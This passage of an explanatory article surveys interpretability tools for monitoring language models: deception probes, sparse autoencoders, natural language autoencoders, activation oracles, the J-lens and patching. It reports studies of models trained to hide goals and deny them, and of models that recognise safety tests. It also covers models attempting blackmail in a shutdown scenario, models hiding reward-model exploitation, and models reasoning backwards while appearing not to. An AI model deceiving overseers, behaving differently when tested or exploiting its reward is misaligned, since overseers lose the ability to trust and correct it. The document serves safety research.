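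A probe also doesn't depend on the model writing anything incriminating. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the research organization FAR.AI, tested this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Two organisms gave the same denial of a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so nobody could tell from the transcript alone which model was lying, but their probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

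The training data contained much plainer lies. Half of its 163,016 transcripts include a statement that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, such as the result of a tool call. To test a model, the researchers append a question like "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. Probes trained this way also recognized false answers by Chinese models on politically sensitive topics (AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model) and agents' steps toward a hidden side task (AUROC up to 0.987).

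Results on hidden goals were uneven, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.997 across eight organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a much simpler measure, which was how likely the model was to answer "No" rather than "Yes" when asked whether it had been truthful. It did about as well as the trained probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. This suggests that much of what the probe found was also available in the model's output probabilities. Those probabilities are still internal information, because they cover words the model never writes, so the comparison doesn't show that reading the text is enough.

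One organism also shows how much a probe's result can depend on the situation. The researchers trained it to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional company's GPUs and to deny doing so. With an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials. With a free user, for whom the organism behaves normally, it flagged 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" in its hidden goal when the goal is inactive. If so, a developer who probes a model before release may miss a dangerous behavior that the test doesn't activate.

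### When the probe learns something else

A probe finds whatever best separates its training examples, which may not be the property its builders intended. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer who says that the Sun goes around the Earth. Most of the probes looked accurate at first on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers all came after an instruction to play a character, and the true ones after an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could classify every answer correctly just by recognizing the instruction.

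The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character instruction. The score of one probe, which works by asking the model whether it lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. This is well below chance, so the probe usually rated the true answer as more of a lie than the false one.

A further test suggests why. The researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared the answers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Every earlier probe but one scored below chance on such pairs, and the exception scored 0.000 on a different test. The probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which usually accompanies lying in the probes' training data because models are trained to be both honest and obedient.

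Adding more data doesn't remove such a correlate if all the data contains it. The probe with the largest training set of those tested, almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.032 on the bracket test. von Klinski and colleagues got much better results with a small change, adding examples where the instructions require a wrong answer. Their probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character instruction. It also had perfect scores on the bracket test and two similar ones, but they had designed its training data to remove exactly those correlates, and they expect that others remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on a question about lying passed all three tests but scored 0.171 on the character comparison.

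They didn't test the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose training data is more varied. Variety seems to help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that trivial changes in wording could make probes fail if they were trained only on neutrally written pairs. It also found that adding four writing styles to the training data produced probes that worked on styles absent from that data. Other probes fail to distinguish false sentences from attempts to deceive. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned models, reports that published deception probes often flag harmless sarcasm and text that a model is only reciting.

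Deception may also be too broad a target for a single probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by only 0.032 with one general-purpose probe. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they chose after seeing the results, so that figure is an upper bound. They advise developers to decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each, though this leaves developers without a probe for any kind they didn't anticipate.

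Even a probe that generalizes well shows only that a direction in the activations correlates with a property. The model may not use that direction. Researchers can check by changing the activations along the direction and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the probe is weak evidence about how the model works, but it may still work well as a detector, because detection only requires the correlation to hold on new cases.

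### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels, and they can latch on to surface correlates. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help with both problems. An SAE learns from unlabeled activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which typically has between 16,000 and a million entries. An encoder computes a strength fᵢ for every dictionary feature, with most strengths at zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training looks for the encoder and dictionary that minimize

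‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features with nonzero strength).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. (Some versions penalize the sum of the strengths instead of the count.)

The three arrows from the earlier example show why the penalty is necessary. French and code together gave the vector (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary containing the three arrows can rebuild it exactly from French and code at strength 1 each, or from all three arrows, because adding the same amount of each cancels out. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the version with two features and 0.3 for the version with three. French alone, at its best strength of 0.5, leaves an error of 0.75, which with its penalty of 0.1 makes a total of 0.85. The correct version, French and code, therefore has the lowest total. With λ = 1, using no features gives the lowest total, an error of 1, so too large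 a penalty makes the SAE drop real content.

A dictionary feature begins as an unnamed direction. A language model, or less often a researcher, names it by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. The result is hard to check because, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare it with.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team built detectors for harmful requests and tested them on new datasets, which included kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on the new data, with an AUROC above 0.999. A single dictionary feature couldn't separate the training examples.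 A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. The team had expected a detector based on a few features to do better there because it would ignore surface correlates.

The problem arises partly because the dictionary loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations scored almost the same on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Retraining the SAE on conversations narrowed this gap only to 0.039. Smith and colleagues offer other possible explanations: harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts, or the dictionary may represent the surface correlates just as well as the real signal. They couldn't determine which explanations applied, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

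The result also held beyond harmful requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on 113 classification tasks. For the SAE method, they picked up to 128 dictionary features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then tested whether adding this method to five standard ones improved performance when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. With plenty of training data, the SAE method was chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding it brought no average gain when data was scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, it did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and it often generalized worse when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

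SAEs were useful for finding something nobody had thought to label. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The team might never have noticed this with a linear probe alone, which could have learned to look for question marks. Removing such differences from the data improved the training of both kinds of detector, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's winning result.

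Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets without using an SAE. One simple way to do this is to read the texts that a linear probe scores highest. But training a linear probe requires a labeled property. With an SAE, researchers can find candidate properties before they have one in mind, and Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behavior. Researchers can then train an ordinary probe to detect a candidate found this way.

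### How much depends on the original run

A probe may detect only the words a model has read, as the probes of Li and colleagues perhaps did, or it may detect what the model computed from them. Oldfield, Im and colleagues designed an experiment in October 2026 to distinguish these two cases (*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*).

In one study, researchers showed four open-weight models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to choose between two answers without writing any reasoning. It saw every story twice, once with a hint from the user favoring one answer and once without. A monitor saw only a run with the hint in which the model gave the suggested answer, and had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The text alone isn't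 enough to tell, because a model swayed by the hint produces the same text as one that would have given that answer anyway.

The monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights for the monitored model, trained to answer a yes-or-no question about a conversation and switched on only after the conversation had ended. Such a monitor can use activations from every layer and token. In a check, it could detect whether the researchers had added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, a change that left no trace in the text.

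Oldfield and colleagues then trained the same kind of monitor on activations from altered copies of each conversation. One copy paraphrased the story. Another kept every word but put the exchange into a single user message. A third kept the words and format but added a notice at the top that this was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives their AUROCs, along with those of two simpler methods.

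| Source of the prediction | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased story | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, replay notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
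| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the best result for every model, but only by 0.004 to 0.014 over the best altered copy. For Gemma 4 12B, the uncertainty range of that advantage included zero. The advantage is roughly 1% to 3% of the monitors' improvement over guessing, which scores 0.5. On a second task, with a planted instruction to approve a code change, the advantage was similar, at about 0.01 for the two models tested.

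The experiment shows that the original run adds little to a close rerun. The altered copies went through the same model, which processed nearly the same words with the same weights and so repeated much of the same computation, including any tendency to give in to hints. The experiment didn't compare activations with an outside reader of the transcript, so it doesn't show that such a reader could have found the other 97% or more in the text. The identical denials in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues are better evidence for that comparison, because the words were the same and the models differed, and a probe supplied evidence about the model that the transcript could not.

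The original run mattered more when paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference, which happened in 13% to 17% of the test stories. All methods did worse on these stories. The model's confidence in its answer, a strong predictor overall, lost up to 0.275 in AUROC. The monitors trained on original activations did best for all four models, often by a wider margin than they had overall. Activations recomputed from the saved tokens worked almost as well as live ones, so developers who keep exact transcripts can run such a monitor later.

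Original activations also helped in a version of the task where the monitor had to predict whether the model would follow the hint before the model had seen it. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from the model's leanings on a particular question, and not only from traces of the hint's influence. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Their models made a single choice between two words, so the experiment doesn't show how much the original activations would add when a model works through many steps toward a plan it never writes down.

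## Translating activations into words

A probe detects only the property its builders trained it on, and someone has to name the features in an SAE's dictionary. Researchers have tried to avoid choosing properties and naming features by having a language model describe activations in English, without any set of labels. People or another model can then read the descriptions much as they would read a chain of thought. Anthropic published the most developed version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe training NLAs for three Claude models and using them in checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

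### Rebuilding a vector from its description

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. For an activation h from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, training works as follows:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, h replaces the usual token embedding.
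2. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, usually as four or five short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one h came from, reads the description. It never sees h or the original text. A learned linear map turns its last activation into ĥ, an estimate of h.
4. The training program computes the error ‖h − ĥ‖² and updates both models.

The reconstructor learns from the error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

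If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the model, it writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut documents off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. Because Claude saw only the text, an NLA starts out summarizing the input text.

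Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7. The supervised stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective favors informative text because the description is the reconstructor's only input. If h encodes that the user is a nurse and the description leaves this out, ĥ will probably lack it too, which increases the error. On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, although one score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

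The descriptions can be false, since the reward compares two vectors and nothing in training checks the text against the facts. The two models could even develop a private code. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To look for such codes in the final NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

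A description can be false in its ordinary meaning and still earn a reward. One activation came from a text about Korean historical records, and its description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The name could still help the reconstructor because it points toward Korean history.

### The Opus 4.6 audit

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts the model in a simulated company, where it learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the scenario was a test, but its activations, translated into words, included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

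To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and a language model graded whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts.

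The measure counts a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so it is sensitive to errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. To check for this, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and 4% is close to the 5% that such a grader would flag by mistake. Some flagged descriptions also contain only a remark that a question resembles those in a known benchmark, which is weaker than a suspicion of being tested.

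Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower that suspicion. They rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like real use, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a chatty message from someone in a lab. Measured recognition fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised measured recognition on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered it. The measure therefore seems to move with the model's suspicion, but a score of 20% doesn't mean the model puts the chance of a test at 20%.

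Despite the striking transcript, the NLA's descriptions showed less test recognition across the blackmail evaluation than the written text did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's statements that it was being tested, so the absence of something from a translation is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

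The NLA was more useful for suggesting what to investigate. Anthropic had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the program that scores its answers, and to hide this. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12% of runs without access to the training data, while agents with only SAEs or conversation almost never did. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, while NLAs at two-thirds depth produced no mention of the scoring program.

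NLAs also take much more compute than probes, because they generate hundreds of tokens of text for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Activation oracles

An NLA description may not mention the property a researcher cares about. An activation oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, lets the researcher ask about that property directly. The oracle is a language model that takes activations and a question, such as what language a text is in or whether the model being studied is aware of an evaluation, and answers in words.

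Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. In one example, a user asks an assistant to build a logical paradox out of quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. It learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answer better if they first train on reconstructing the surrounding text from activations. The training data can cover only properties researchers already know how to establish, so an answer about deception or hidden goals depends on the oracle generalizing from easier questions.

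The question can also mislead the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their Opus 4.6 verbalizers into oracles and found that simply rewording the question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an NLA description that mentions Russian, because nothing in the verbalizer's prompt suggested it.

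A much simpler way to prepare oracles is to train a model to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came just before the activation. This often worked as well as NLA training and took less compute.

### The J-space

NLAs and oracles both depend on text written by a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) instead uses the weights of the model being studied to turn an activation into a ranked list of words.

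The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the fact that a small change to an activation in the middle of the network changes the vectors in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. A matrix, the Jacobian, gives the approximate size and direction of these changes. The researchers averaged this matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. Leaving out a normalization step, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are then

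scores = W J h,

where W is the matrix the model already uses to score tokens after its last layer. Averaging over many prompts picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, instead of its effect in one particular context.

Suppose, for example, that each activation has two numbers, and the final layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and "ant" as (0, 1). Suppose also that the layers after layer 20 swap the two numbers on average. J then turns a layer-20 activation of (0.2, 3) into (3, 0.2), which scores 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant". The logit lens, an older method, skips J and would rank "ant" first.

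Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of vectors one can build by adding up a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, with positive strengths. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were active at a time in the middle layers. The active directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

This small share strongly influences reasoning. When Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-lens but not in the text. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, which in the example above would turn (0.2, 3) into (3, 0.2), the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

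Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They used a separate method to find the direction for each unstated concept, then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping only the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although that part accounted for 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also held the concept's J-space strengths fixed.

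The J-space seems to serve as working memory for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token left Sonnet 4.5 about as good as before at multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment. The heaviest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on questions like the spider example almost to zero. The intervention hurt performance on math problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that a chain of thought can replace some of this memory.

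Other processing bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. They warn that sufficiently practiced misbehavior might also bypass the J-space.

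They tested the safety implications in the blackmail scenario, this time with Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair, and also "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" cut the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71% to 3% and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in most responses, but some of its good behavior had depended on recognizing the test.

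The J-lens can't invent a sentence, but it leaves more of the interpretation to the reader. For example, the word "leverage" could reflect a plan or a recognition that someone else might have one. The basic method also covers only concepts that a single token in the vocabulary can express, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

### Invented details and text-only readers

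The NLA's errors are easiest to measure in its claims about the input text, because researchers can check those against the text. The Decoder reports that the NLA's descriptions of general topics were right about 64% of the time, and specific details such as quotations and numbers 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They recommend reading for themes, especially those that recur across neighboring tokens, because repeated claims were more often true. But they showed this only for claims about the input. Claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked against the text, and nobody knows whether repetition is as good a guide to their accuracy.

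A description can also identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor without explaining much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a method close to Anthropic's. His descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

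A true description may still add nothing to what a reader could get from the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two earlier translation methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an oracle. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without any training. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question, without activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

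| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A further experiment showed how a translator could succeed without finding anything in the activations beyond the input text. The researchers trained one model to recover that text from the activations, then had another model answer the questions from the recovered text alone. This did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question, so the translator may work out what the text was and answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers arranged for the translator to know facts that the model it was translating didn't, it gave answers from its own knowledge and attributed them to that model's activations.

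These results show that the benchmark can't distinguish a good translator from a well-informed reader of the text. They don't rule out that activations contain extra information, and they come from small models and methods older than the NLA. But the same worry applies to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also cites a finding by Anurin that publicly released NLAs largely summarize their input. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, with a loss equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what the descriptions convey therefore can't be specific to one model. In a newer study that Oldfield and colleagues cite, Karvonen and three members of the NLA team found that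 access to activations didn't improve predictions of a model's behavior.

Anthropic's researchers reply that an NLA can't copy its input, since a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. This rules out copying the whole text but not summarizing it. They also speculate that the verbalizer adds fewer inferences of its own than a model that rereads the transcript, because it receives a single activation. They accept that a verbalizer could describe things the activation doesn't contain. In practice, they treat translations as hypotheses and test them by other means.

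### Testing a translation

A harder test for a translator is whether it can find something that the text can't reveal. Researchers have built models for this test by training them to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to several of these models with the same prompt, so the prompt gives no clue to which word each one is hiding. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and translates the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models. On a more realistic task, detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, the NLAs did worse than the best existing methods but better than a baseline without access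 to the models' internals.

Researchers can also edit a translation and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't tell the model to choose odd numbers, so the result suggests the description had captured something the model was using. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

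A match by the NLA's own reconstructor is weaker evidence because the two halves of an NLA are trained together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes also scoring descriptions with an independently trained reconstructor and judging each claim separately. It also argues that a claim can affect the reconstruction even when what it describes doesn't affect the model's behavior, so researchers still have to test for that effect, as they do with a probe's direction.

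The most convincing confirmation of NLA descriptions so far came from training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. There is no comparable data to search for confirmation that a model suspects it is being tested, so the evidence for that still rests on indirect checks, such as making the prompts more realistic.

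## Using activations to test whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A chain of thought can look like a complete derivation even if the model reached its answer before writing any of the reasoning. Activations can help researchers find out whether that happened. In the simplest test, which uses only the model's text, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the reasoning mentions using it.

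### Hints that models use but don't mention

Yanda Chen and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

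Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that favored the same wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

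Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints applied social pressure. The rate was 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation and 53.9% for a claim that a Stanford professor favored the answer, compared with 79.4% for a hint that came from unauthorized access to the answer key.

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score. Young suggests the increase may be because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model. Even on the same transcripts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with the Sonnet judge and 98.9% with a second scoring method that began with a keyword search. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some of the switches in answers may be due to chance. Guan and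 colleagues used 30 runs of each kind to address this.

The reasoning text still reveals much more about what influenced a model than the final answer does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. In 11.8%, the model acknowledged the hint in neither place.

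METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, replied to the hint studies in August 2025. A hint that gives away the answer takes no work to use, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. METR instead gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text. The finding supports the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues. It also means that low acknowledgment rates on easy hints are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect misbehavior that requires long reasoning.

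Hint tests may also set the wrong standard for faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests count every omission as unfaithful, which assumes that a network's computation could be written out cleanly as a series of steps. A model processes many things in parallel, so any readable account has to leave some of them out.

A hint test can show that the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, but not how the model reached that answer or whether the written steps contributed to it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. It recommends checking chains of thought with causal methods such as activation patching.

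### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a model has to add 17 and 25 and double the result. It writes that the sum is 42, then answers 84. To test whether the answer came from the written sum, researchers could:

1. Replace "42" with "52" in the text, run the model on it and save the activations at that token.
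2. Run the model on the original text, but insert the saved activations at the token "42".
3. Compare the new answer with the old one.

If the answer changes to 104, the model was using the sum it had written. If it stays at 84, the model probably got the sum some other way, for example by adding 17 and 25 again.

In this example, the researchers could also edit the text and let the model continue. Young describes a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. Patching is more precise because it can target a single layer. It can also transfer unverbalized content, which no edit to the text can isolate.

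The effect is often partial, so researchers need a way to measure it. Li and colleagues used patching in their study of questions with a hint from a supposed expert. They inserted activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and calculated

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted),

where m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch undoes half of the hint's effect.

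The hint led DeepSeek-14B to choose the wrong option on 112 of 398 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint. If some small part of the network had caused these changes, patching it should have restored the correct answer more in those cases than in matched cases where the model had resisted the hint. A scan of many layers and tokens found some places where this seemed true. The difference disappeared when the researchers tested the selected places separately and on new cases, as one would expect if the scan had picked up noise.

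The model's deference to experts may be spread across many parts of the network, or the seven tests Li and colleagues ran may all have been too weak to find its source. Of the chains of thought they examined, 73% mentioned the expert. But without a reliable place to intervene, they couldn't test whether those mentions reflected how the hint had influenced the answer.

Their study of security flaws is more encouraging but still ambiguous. Removing one direction from the model's activations changed some of its verdicts, but it also eliminated the written step of identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. The researchers removed the direction both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the verdicts may have changed because the written step was gone, or because the direction influenced them without going through the text. Telling these explanations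 apart would take a further experiment that restores the written step while keeping the direction removed.

### Tracing the path to an answer

Patching requires researchers to choose where to intervene. Circuit tracing first tries to map the route from the prompt to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

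The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks that uses 30 million features, with only a few active at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has to reproduce the networks' outputs. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's output. They removed the weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps that led to the answer.

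For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut that ran alongside these two steps. To check the graph against the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

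In another case, the researchers gave the model a hard problem involving a cosine, along with a suggested answer, and asked it to check the result. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the chain of thought appeared to justify the suggestion, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

In a simplified example of working backwards, a user asks for five times the cosine of some large number and suggests that the answer is 4. An honest calculation would find the cosine first and then multiply it by 5. A model that can't compute the cosine can instead divide 4 by 5, write that the cosine is 0.8, and multiply 0.8 by 5 to "confirm" the suggestion. The written steps are in the normal order, but the model derived 0.8 from the suggested answer.

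Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, while the graph indicated that it had guessed.

A hint test on the cosine problem could have shown that the suggestion affected the answer. The graph also gives an account of how the model used the suggestion, which makes it much stronger evidence that the written steps did not produce the answer. But the graph covers only one problem, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those successes. The case shows that a model can reason backwards while appearing to reason forwards, but not how often this happens.

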